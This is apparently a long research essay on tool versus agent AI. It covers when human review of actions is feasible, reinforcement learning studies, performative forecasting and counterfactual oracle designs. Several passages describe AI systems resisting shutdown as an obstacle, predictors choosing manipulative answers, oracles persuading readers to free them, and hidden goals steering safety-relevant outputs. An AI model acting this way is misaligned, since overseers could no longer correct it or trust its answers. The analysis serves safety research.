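The argument about driving extends to other work. Let r be the time a person needs to review a proposed action, c the time that messages take to reach the person and return, and d the time within which the action has to happen. Approval is possible only if

r + c ≤ d

If a system makes n proposals an hour and there are m reviewers, they can keep up only if

n × r ≤ 3,600 × m

with r in seconds. This gives four tests of whether a task needs an agent:

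- Speed: does the action have to happen sooner than a person can review it? An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to open.
- Volume: are there more actions than the available people can review?
- Feedback: does each step depend on the result of the one before? If not, a person can approve the whole plan at once. If so, nobody can review step five until step four has happened, and n grows with the number of steps.
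- Reach: is the supervisor too far away or cut off? When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, the descent took about seven minutes, but a radio signal needed about eleven to reach Earth.

Either speed or reach can be enough to rule out human approval of each step. Whether volume does so depends on how many reviewers someone is willing to pay. Feedback alone never requires an agent, because a tool can propose one step, wait for a person to carry it out and report the result, and then propose the next. Feedback matters when the steps are also fast or very numerous.

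Only actions with effects outside the computer count here. When a program scores ten million molecules and prints the best fifty, the scoring doesn't count, and its only output is a list for people to review.

| Task | Speed | Volume | Feedback | Reach | Does it need an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Too fast | Too many | Yes | Signal can fail | Yes, unless a person drives |
| High-frequency trading | Too fast | Too many | Yes | Good | Yes, under present market rules |
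| Cyber defence | Too fast during an attack | Often too many | Yes | Usually good | For containing attacks, not for most repairs |
| Laboratory work | Mostly slow | Manageable in batches | Yes | Good | Mostly not |
| Drug design | Slow | Few | Yes, over months | Good | No |
| Mathematical proof | Slow | Few | Mainly from a proof checker | Good | No |

High-frequency trading programs place orders within millionths of a second, so people can only set limits beforehand and watch. Watching may not be enough to prevent large losses. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. But the need for speed comes from the rules of the market. If an exchange collected orders and matched them once every ten minutes, a person would have time to approve the large ones. Whether a task like this needs an agent therefore depends partly on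 whether anybody needs it done so quickly.

In cyber defence, only some decisions need a system that acts by itself. Suppose an organization's software raises 10,000 alarms a day and each takes two minutes to review. That is about 333 hours of work, enough for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Most alarms could wait, but some can't, because malicious software may copy itself to the next machine within seconds. A sensible compromise is to let the defending software take steps that are easy to undo, such as cutting one laptop off from the network, and have people review them afterwards. Steps that are hard to undo, such as wiping a server, would still need a person's approval first.

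Most decisions in laboratory work can wait for a person's approval, although the physical handling involved makes it look like a task for an agent. A chemist can approve the next experiment while the current one is still running, and can approve a robot's list of 384 samples all at once. Keeping a vessel at 37°C takes constant small corrections, but a thermostat can make them. Waiting for the chemist to wake up would delay overnight work by several hours, which is a real drawback but a much smaller problem than waiting for approval while driving.

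Drug design is slower still. After the computer produces a shortlist, chemists must make and test the molecules, and clinical trials take years, so a day spent reviewing the shortlist adds almost no delay. In mathematics, a program may try thousands of steps without supervision, and a proof checker may reject most of them. A rejected step harms no one, and people can examine the finished proof for as long as they like.

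In staged development, a predictor would do work such as finding flaws in a design or proposing experiments, which is closer to drug design and proof than to driving. None of the four tests rules out having people review this work before they use it, if they have time.

### Designing a car and driving it

One commenter in the 2012 discussion answered the driving objection by suggesting that people ask the tool "how do I build an automated car?" The tool would return drawings, software and a list of tests. Engineers could debate these for a year and change what they disliked before building the car. Designing a car passes the tests of speed and volume that driving fails, so wanting driverless cars is no reason to let the system that designs them act by itself.

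Somebody replied that this doesn't help a person who needs a ride in the next hour. The timing objection is weak, since people can build the cars beforehand, but the reply does point to a problem the answer leaves open. Once the car is on the road, it acts without anyone approving its turns. The engineers have approved only the design, and that one approval has to cover everything the car will do. At ten steering and braking decisions a second and an average speed of 30 km/h, driving 50 million miles involves nearly 100 billion decisions.

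Engineers can't foresee 100 billion decisions by reading a design, particularly if much of the software was produced by training. They test the car in simulation, then on the road with a person ready to take over, then without one in a few cities, and they count crashes. This works for cars because the failures are separate and limited. A crash can kill people, but the damage is local, and the company can correct the fault or, like Uber and Cruise, give up. Karnofsky objected to switching on a supposedly Friendly AGI because it would not allow this kind of gradual testing. If an agent's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, its designers need much better grounds for trusting it before they release it, and experience with self-driving cars doesn't show how to get them.

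Driving is therefore a good objection to having only tools, but not to building them first, since staged development includes building agents later.

A guardrail could also check each manoeuvre while the car is on the road. If each check took a hundredth of a second, the guardrail would be fast enough, but the car would still be an agent.

### Narrow agents and general ones

Another participant in 2012 accepted that a robot car is an agent but doubted that it was the kind to worry about. The participant argued that it only drives people around, that it can't alter the world to make its own job easier, and that customers will avoid cars that drive in frightening ways. On this view, the dangerous systems are those that act unchecked over a very broad range, and the need for driverless cars is no evidence that anyone needs such systems. Someone else added that a useful AI can have a mundane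 aim, such as finding a fast route without hitting anybody, while legislatures, courts and individuals keep making the larger decisions.

An agent is narrow because of the limits on what it can do and what it knows, and a mundane goal is not enough without them. In an example from the same debate, someone tells a superintelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and it sends other motorists manipulative emails so that they stay home. It can do this because of what it knows about people and because it has access to email. A real robot car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and it needs to predict what a pedestrian will do in the next few seconds, but it has no way to persuade other motorists to stay home. Such limits are also easier to inspect than an agent's goal.

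The argument from narrowness works well for driving, trading and thermostats. Running a company is a harder case, because no short list of permitted actions covers it. A chief executive may have to settle a strike, buy a factory and apologize to a customer in the same week.

Most of these decisions are slow, however. Directors can take days over a factory and often weeks over a merger, so a tool could lay out the options and leave the choice to them. The number of decisions is a bigger difficulty, though perhaps not as big as it first appears. A firm with 2,000 non-routine decisions a day, each taking five minutes to review, would need about 21 full-time reviewers. A firm with thousands of employees already has more managers than that. Narrow agents could do the routine work, such as reordering stock, scheduling lorries and blocking suspicious payments, within limits set by a person.

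A company run this way would have no general agent, so it would be slower than a company that had one. Competition from faster companies might push it to take people out of more decisions. Its reviewers might also become careless. Someone who has already approved 90 sensible proposals in a day is likely to read the next one less closely, and may not notice that the proposals add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole.

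Someone or something also has to coordinate the narrow agents. If a fire closes a warehouse, the stock orders, lorry routes and promises to customers all have to change in ways that fit together. Managers with a good tool could make these changes in an afternoon. If the firm instead installs a planner that instructs all the narrow agents and adjusts the instructions as results come in, the planner can do anything those agents can do together. The firm has then built a general agent, even though each part is still limited to a short list of permitted actions.

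## Do systems that act become more capable than systems that only answer?

Driving needs a system that acts, because nobody can approve each turn in time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's proposal, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes the much broader claim that agents will beat tools at almost everything, including prediction. If he is right, a developer who stops at a predictor will have a weaker research assistant than one who builds an agent. A weaker assistant might still be good enough for alignment research, so the size of the gap matters.

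### How much time review costs

Gwern's economic argument is about speed. Suppose a process takes 20 minutes, and a person spends ten of them reviewing what the machine proposes. Even if the machine became infinitely fast, the process would still take ten minutes, so it can only double in speed. In general, if review takes a share h of the original time and the machine's part becomes s times faster,

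speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which can never exceed 1/h. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

The law also shows how the temptation to remove the reviewer grows as the machine gets faster. At the start, removing the reviewer cuts the process from 20 minutes to 10. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, it cuts the process from 10.1 minutes to six seconds.

Reviewers can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but Gwern writes that from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

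The formula describes one decision at a time. If proposals don't depend on each other, a firm can avoid delay by hiring more reviewers. Review also adds relatively little time to slow work such as drug design. The argument is therefore strong for trading and much weaker for research advice. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

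### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern gives more weight to a second argument, that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. He counts many choices as actions: which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the network and which experiment to run.

Suppose engineers want to know the temperature, between 0°C and 100°C, at which a battery fails. Finding it to within a tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 tests if they fix all the tests beforehand, but only ten if they choose each test after seeing the last result, because each test can then halve the remaining range. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

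His most impressive real example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional level to better than any person, partly because it encountered positions that never occurred in those games.

Few of these choices require an agent that acts without approval. A tool could suggest the ten battery tests one at a time for a person to carry out. Concentrating on one part of a text affects nothing outside the computer, and models that only predict text already do it through a mechanism called attention. However, a predictor is not trained on results. AlphaGo's second stage of training rewarded winning, and the improvement suggests that a system can be much less capable without such training. But Go, unlike alignment research, has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions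 of games and score them all.

### An agent can always do nothing

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer. Where acting doesn't help, it can make that choice and equal the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. Let T be the set of strategies that only answer, A the larger set that also includes acting, and V(s) the value of strategy s. Because A contains all of T,

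max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategy in each set, and training may not find the best one. A larger set takes longer to search. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it has to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. He also concedes that training an agent can take much more computation, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". On a fixed training budget, the tool could end up more capable.

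The proof also leaves out safety. Suppose a tool earns a firm $100 million a year and an agent earns $120 million, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so the agent is worth only $70 million a year and the firm should choose the tool.

Gwern could answer that a good agent would notice the danger and do nothing, which would restore the inequality. But the agent would have to rank outcomes as its owners do, and getting it to do so is the alignment problem. The owners would also have to know they had such an agent before they switched it on.

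### Long tasks and wanting

In a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to people who found it reassuring that language models did not seem to want anything. The models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and Soares thinks these are more or less the same fact. He argues that things go wrong in any long project, and a system that switched to a new aim after each setback would never finish. A system that does finish must therefore keep returning to the same target.

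Soares defines wanting by behaviour alone: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate. He adds that a system may want something other than what its developers trained it for, much as people invented birth control although evolution selected them for passing on their genes. He warns that if such a system is good at getting round obstacles, it will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

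The word "wanting" is ambiguous. If it means only that a system reliably reaches its target, then success at long tasks implies wanting almost by definition, as Soares partly admits, but this doesn't show that the system is dangerous. The danger is real if "wanting" means that the system holds on to its target when people try to change it, but linking that behavior to success at long tasks requires evidence.

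A route planner and an obedient driver together meet Soares's definition, because the planner finds a new way to the same address after every wrong turn. Yet it drops that address as soon as the driver enters another. A system might be just as persistent over a year-long project and still accept new instructions. In a comment under the post, a reviewer complained that it was unclear what Soares was arguing against and listed possibilities he had not discussed, including a system that prioritizes acting with integrity over finishing its task.

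A person can also hold the goal. The head of a five-year research project could ask a tool every morning how to deal with the previous day's setback. Together they would keep returning to the goal, even if the tool kept no memory overnight. Staged development could handle long tasks this way, but this would take up the person's time.

Evidence on the link itself is limited. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares agents' scores on simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, where 1 would be perfect. This fits the idea that long tasks need a system that can recover from setbacks. But a stronger model tends to do better on most tests, which could produce the same correlation, and the tests do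 not show whether an agent would resist a change of target.

### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of AI systems can provide general abilities without a general agent. People value AI for services, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability, so separate systems can provide them. Building a new service is also a set of tasks, such as defining what it should do and designing, testing and repairing it. Once AI systems can do these tasks, the collection can grow to meet any demand for new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Some of the services are agents, such as the one that drives the car, but each has a bounded job.

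This arrangement helps with safety because engineers can test each part separately and have independent systems look for faults in each other's designs. In response to the argument about speed, Drexler says people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, so their oversight need not slow it down. He concludes that self-modifying general agents offer "no compelling value". He still expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to and the services would make it easier.

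Drexler's conclusion is partly true by definition. He intends "comprehensive" to mean as much as "general", so his services include coordinating other services and even building agents, and he treats an agent as one more service. Gwern's proof has the same weakness because it treats a tool as an agent that does nothing. These definitions don't settle which kind of system would work better for the same money.

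Coordination is the hardest part of Drexler's scheme, because a service that directs all the others is close to a general agent. Drexler writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. His forecast has been partly right so far. He expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialized systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code and summarize contracts. However, companies still develop a model and then release it as a product, which is closer to his picture than to an agent that rewrites itself while in use.

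Bengio and colleagues have a different reason to think that a predictor could keep up. They expect it to reason better if it learns causes as well as correlations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for instance, but pushing the needle up doesn't prevent the storm. A system that knows only the correlation will make a bad forecast once somebody moves the needle. Knowing causes should help most in unfamiliar situations, such as forecasting how an agent that nobody has built yet would behave.

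Observation alone often fails to reveal causes. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both fit the same records, and someone may have to change A and see whether B changes to tell which is true. Gwern is right that acting can supply knowledge that a fixed set of data lacks. But people can carry out the experiments that a predictor proposes, and the scientific literature already describes many experiments. We can still only hypothesize about how much causal knowledge would improve a large predictor, whereas researchers have measured the effect of training on results many times.

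### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train many of them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, using a program to check the answers. In most of these experiments the models still only answer, so comparing them before and after this training shows what it adds when the system's freedom to act stays the same.

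Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for several families of models. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

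Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one try per problem, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 5%. With 128 tries per problem, the trained model still scores 70%, but the base model scores about 99.9%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 tries. During one training run, single-try accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's correct answers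 to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning.

They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's worked answers did extend what a model could solve. These results suggest that most of the ability comes from learning to predict, which is encouraging for predictors. But a correct answer among 256 is useful only to someone who can recognize it. Recognizing it is easy when a program can check the answers but hard in alignment research, where a model that is usually right on the first try would be much more useful.

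If the base model already has the ability, a better way of choosing its answers might bring it out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without further training. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, which favours answers that are already probable under the base model. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a standard set of mathematics problems and beat it on a programming test.

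The result did not hold up on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while Karan and Du's method gave no consistent improvement. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. The base model could apparently do most of the reasoning once a few tokens were chosen for it. Those choices nearly doubled the length of the answers.

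*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar test on 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. The base model solved each one within 64 tries. But in another experiment, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that long training can add some reasoning ability.

In other experiments, reinforcement learning added more capability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of the puzzles in one artificial family, even with 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show how this can happen in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "`ae` becomes `c`" and "`bc` becomes `a`". The model then had to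 reduce long strings to a single letter, within a length limit too short to apply one rule at a time.

During reinforcement learning the model began to combine rules, for example turning `bae` directly into `a`. It had never seen such a shortcut in its earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could solve problems of the hardest kind within 16 tries. A version trained only on its own successful answers also found some shortcuts, but many broke the rules. This happened because it copied every step of a successful answer, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures, which discouraged steps that were more common in the failures.

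Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model that simplified logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, with 40 problems each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 tries, whereas the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. In the string experiment, though, useful shortcuts appeared reliably only when the model had already been trained on long chains of rules applied one after another.

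These tests favour shortcuts, since the length limit rules out the slow method that the base model knows, but they are good evidence that training on results can build new procedures out of familiar parts. The experiments on ordinary mathematics suggest that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Both conclusions come from experiments on fairly small models, and a large company's much longer training might add more. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the limits set by the base model as "largely unbreached".

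### What searching adds

An agent can use the result of one step to choose the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and repeated attempts with only one search each cannot replace that second search.

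Without a search tool, a small language model from 2024 solved almost none of the questions that asked it to compare two things, even with 64 tries. With up to five rounds of searching in each try, it solved 82 of 100. The researchers had not yet trained it with reinforcement learning, so the gain came from access to the tool.

Reinforcement learning added much less. On 100 questions that needed one search after another, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 tries and the original model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If each of those six differences were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the gap could be luck. With a single try, the trained agent did slightly worse, solving 33.5% against 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues call the result a real expansion of ability,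 but they also think training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

Systems become far more capable at some tasks when they can search for information or run a program to see whether it works. These abilities account for much of what the agents of 2026 can do that a model limited to one written answer cannot. Much of the benefit comes from getting information in the middle of a task, which requires less freedom than carrying out plans in the world. Because a search only reads information, developers could let a predictor search a library without allowing it to change anything. A person could also run the searches for the system and paste in the results.

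### The predictions of 2012

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would not be trivial to build, and that it was not obviously how developers would or should build AGI. In 2023, forum members discussed the question in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One said Karnofsky had partly foreseen generative AI. Chatbots that year mostly wrote an answer and left the user to decide what to do with it. But the same participant thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

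Later developments support Gwern on this point. Zhai and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the method of choice for training agents that browse the web, write code and use other tools. Tallinn's remark that a trivial program could turn a predictor into an agent has also held up, although a simple loop around a model is not enough to make a good agent.

Karnofsky wrongly expected developers to write the tools as separate, readable steps. Developers trained them instead, and then rewarded many of them for answers that people liked.

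He was right to assume that software would come to understand a request about as well as a person does. Some of his critics expected this to be much harder. In 2017 Soares gave the example of a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and might flood the room, because more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, mostly interpreted such requests with ordinary common sense. The participant argued that if giving a machine any sensible goal were as hard as the story suggested, GPT-4 should already have been making many such mistakes. Another participant attributed the difference to GPT-4's training, in which it learned to imitate people's language before it learned to follow instructions.

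The Singularity Institute had imagined a machine that maximized a utility function, and the language models of 2023 did not fit that description well. But the institute's worry about goals does not depend on machines misunderstanding people, because a system can understand exactly what its user means and still pursue something else. The participant who praised GPT-4's common sense agreed that power-seeking and deception remained valid concerns.

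Developers built strong predictors before strong agents, as in staged development, but they did not wait until they had used the predictors to learn how to make agents safe.

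## How can a system that only makes predictions still cause harm?

Staged development relies on people being able to use a predictor safely while they work out how to build an agent. A predictor can't steer a car or move money, but people act on its answers, so even an accurate answer can cause harm.

### The cheapest cure

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that the steps of Karnofsky's planning program hide serious problems. The program tries every possible action, but no real program could do that for a question like how to cure a disease, because there are far too many possible plans. Even a route planner uses rules of thumb to decide which routes to check, so its suggestion depends on those rules as well as on what the user wants.

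Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could copy a simple method of prediction from the human brain and run it faster. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they invented methods that no brain uses by itself. A machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much harder to inspect than a single function called `predict`.

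Showing the plan to the user is also hard. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A full explanation of why it recommended moving a pawn would consist of billions of sequences of moves. A useful program has to give a short explanation instead. To pick a good one, it has to predict how the reader will take it, so it ends up choosing words for their effect on a person.

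Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none and the patient will soon die, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was right. The program searched for the reply with the best score, and the score didn't include the patient's survival. Other scoring rules fail differently. If the score measures how well things turn out, a useful lie can score higher than the truth. If it measures the patient's happiness, the program may persuade the patient to take drugs.

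Other participants sensibly proposed keeping the choice of plan separate from the choice of words. In Karnofsky's program, `rate` compares treatments, and `report` prints the best one without considering how the patient will react. A frightening forecast can't be chosen, because it isn't a treatment. Someone else pointed out that the program's answer is false by its own standard, since it denies that the disease will go away and then counts the disappearance as a success. These replies work for a program whose steps people can read. A trained model doesn't come with the two choices separated, so the risk of harm depends heavily on whether its training rewarded the effects of its answers.

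### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is performative if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. If the forecast is 50% or less, most depositors stay calm and a run happens 30% of the time. If it is above 50%, they panic and a run happens 95% of the time. Forecasts of 30% and 95% would then both be accurate.

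One common way to score forecasts is by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the forecast is p and a run then happens with probability q, the expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures inaccuracy and is zero for both of these forecasts. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and it shrinks as the event's probability approaches 0% or 100%. It is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. Training that rewards accuracy on what happens after publication therefore favours the forecast that causes the run, simply because a panic is easier to predict.

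Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when it does, proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

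In the invented example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate, because depositors care only whether it passes 50%. If they react more gradually, the best-scoring forecast can be false as well as harmful. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under squared error, however, the best-scoring forecast is 100%. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, so the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For yes-or-no questions, it gives scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as anyone likes, provided the forecast has limited influence. It also proves that no rule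 can do this in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

These results describe a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, and ordinary training may not produce one. Suppose the newspaper's system starts with a forecast of 40%. Runs then happen 30% of the time, so retraining on the results moves the forecast to 30%, where it stays. If it had started at 60%, it would have moved to 95%. Retraining doesn't compare the two forecasts to see which is easier to get right. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and several similar methods lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. This is a strong reply to the worry about incentives, but the chance of a bank run still depends on the system's starting forecast.

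Developers reintroduce the comparison if they train several versions and keep the best. In population-based training, a computer trains many learners together and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that this can directly select learners that change the world they are predicting. If ten towns each had a bank and a forecaster, and half the forecasters had settled on 95%, copying the best scorers would spread the panic to the other towns. An engineer makes the same selection by hand when choosing between two finished models based on how well their published forecasts did last year.

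Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence events, since people ask for them in order to act on them. The danger, in Heitzig's view, is that a system may have several forecasts that would each be accurate if announced, and could steer events by choosing among them. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder has a 40% chance of success without a forecast. Announcing a chance of 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the actual chance. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%.

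Heitzig would have the system report a range that a rule determines in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. In the simplest version, the range runs from the chance without a forecast (10% here) to the accurate forecast at the end of the chain (40%). This doesn't make the result any better for the founder, who gets a vaguer answer that omits the 90% that could also have come true.

Other proposals change what the system forecasts or how it is scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that give a separate probability of an outcome for each possible action. The newspaper could print one probability of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits and another if it doesn't. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's score is its accuracy minus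 its rival's, a panic that makes forecasting easier for both doesn't raise either one's score.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how it would work. After answering a question, the system usually shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic checker waits to see what happens and rewards the system for accuracy.

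Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, and let h be the share of answers that stay hidden. The expected penalty for a forecast p is

h × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21] + (1 − h) × 0

The 0.21 is now fixed, because nobody saw the forecast in the cases used for scoring, so the best forecast is 30%. A published forecast of 95% could still start a run, but the system would gain nothing from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as alternating between reading the answers and rewarding them, so that the system is never able to influence the world when it has an incentive to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes, since the real state of the world after publication no longer affects the reward.

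The best forecast is the same whether 1% or 50% of the answers are hidden, so hiding 1% is enough to remove the incentive. But the system would learn very slowly, because it would get only one scored answer per hundred questions on average. Getting 1,000 scored answers would take about 100,000 questions, or about 274 years for a newspaper that asked for one forecast a day. Hiding 10% would cut this to about 27 years, but readers would lose one forecast in ten, possibly including an urgent warning. They couldn't replace a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

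Developers can avoid much of this drawback by training on past events, which a new forecast cannot have affected, although these may be a poor guide to unfamiliar events such as the release of a new kind of agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes another variant, in which people read every answer but the system plans with a model of the world where nobody does. The system then depends on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads an answer.

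A counterfactual oracle also predicts what would happen if its forecast stayed hidden, which is slightly different from what people usually want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden, the network correctly predicted 6 for that case, but publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

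Heitzig objects that predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question knows they will read the reply. This objection matters a lot for advice but much less for warnings. For example, a 30% chance of a bank run if nobody reads the forecast is a good reason to guarantee deposits, and it would be a good result if the guarantee made the forecast wrong.

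A tighter limit on staged development is that a machine must be able to check the hidden answers. It can compare a profit forecast with the accounts. For it to check a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even though the answer stays hidden. A question such as "How should we build a safe agent?" may have no result to check against.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. A message of five binary digits allows only 32 answers, which leaves little room for manipulation. But if a question has 1,024 possible answers and people get five digits of the answer from each of two oracles, both halves may be harmless while the combined message is dangerous. And because people read every answer, a single "yes" about the bank can still start the run.

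Both designs work even if the oracle is intelligent enough to find an answer that would persuade its readers to set it free, because the counterfactual oracle gains no reward by escaping and the restricted oracle cannot give that answer. But the counterfactual design assumes that the system pursues the reward its designers defined. A system that learned some other goal during training might use an answer that earns no reward to pursue that goal.

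### Goals inside a network that only predicts

Tallinn suggested in 2011 that even an oracle could have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the chance that its answer is true. In emails that he and Karnofsky published, he worried about dangerous calculations and proposed a test for anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle. They should ask what it would do with an extremely hard question if it prefers a future in which it has the answer. His example was whether P equals NP, an open problem about what computers can solve quickly. Karnofsky replied that this kind of argument had never made sense to him, except for a program that rewrites its own code or collects its own data.

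Karnofsky seems right about the calculation for today's language models. A model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word and then stops, however hard the question is. But it might still have a goal that affects which words it produces.

To predict a strong chess player's moves, a network has to work out what someone trying to win would do. Training on prediction can therefore produce something like planning, which the network could in principle use for an aim of its own. Training might not correct this. If a network forecasts accurately except on one question in a million, where it gives a 1% chance of harm instead of the true 60%, its average squared error rises by only 0.59² / 1,000,000, or about 0.00000035.

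The best reply is that if the hidden aim makes almost no difference to the score, training also puts almost no pressure on the network to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rests its case for safety partly on this point, which is a persuasive reason to think training won't select for such an aim. But the case also requires harmful networks to be rare among those that predict well. Researchers have argued for this assumption about large networks but have not measured it. The paper concedes that a goal-directed process could remain in a network's internal numbers, giving coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety.

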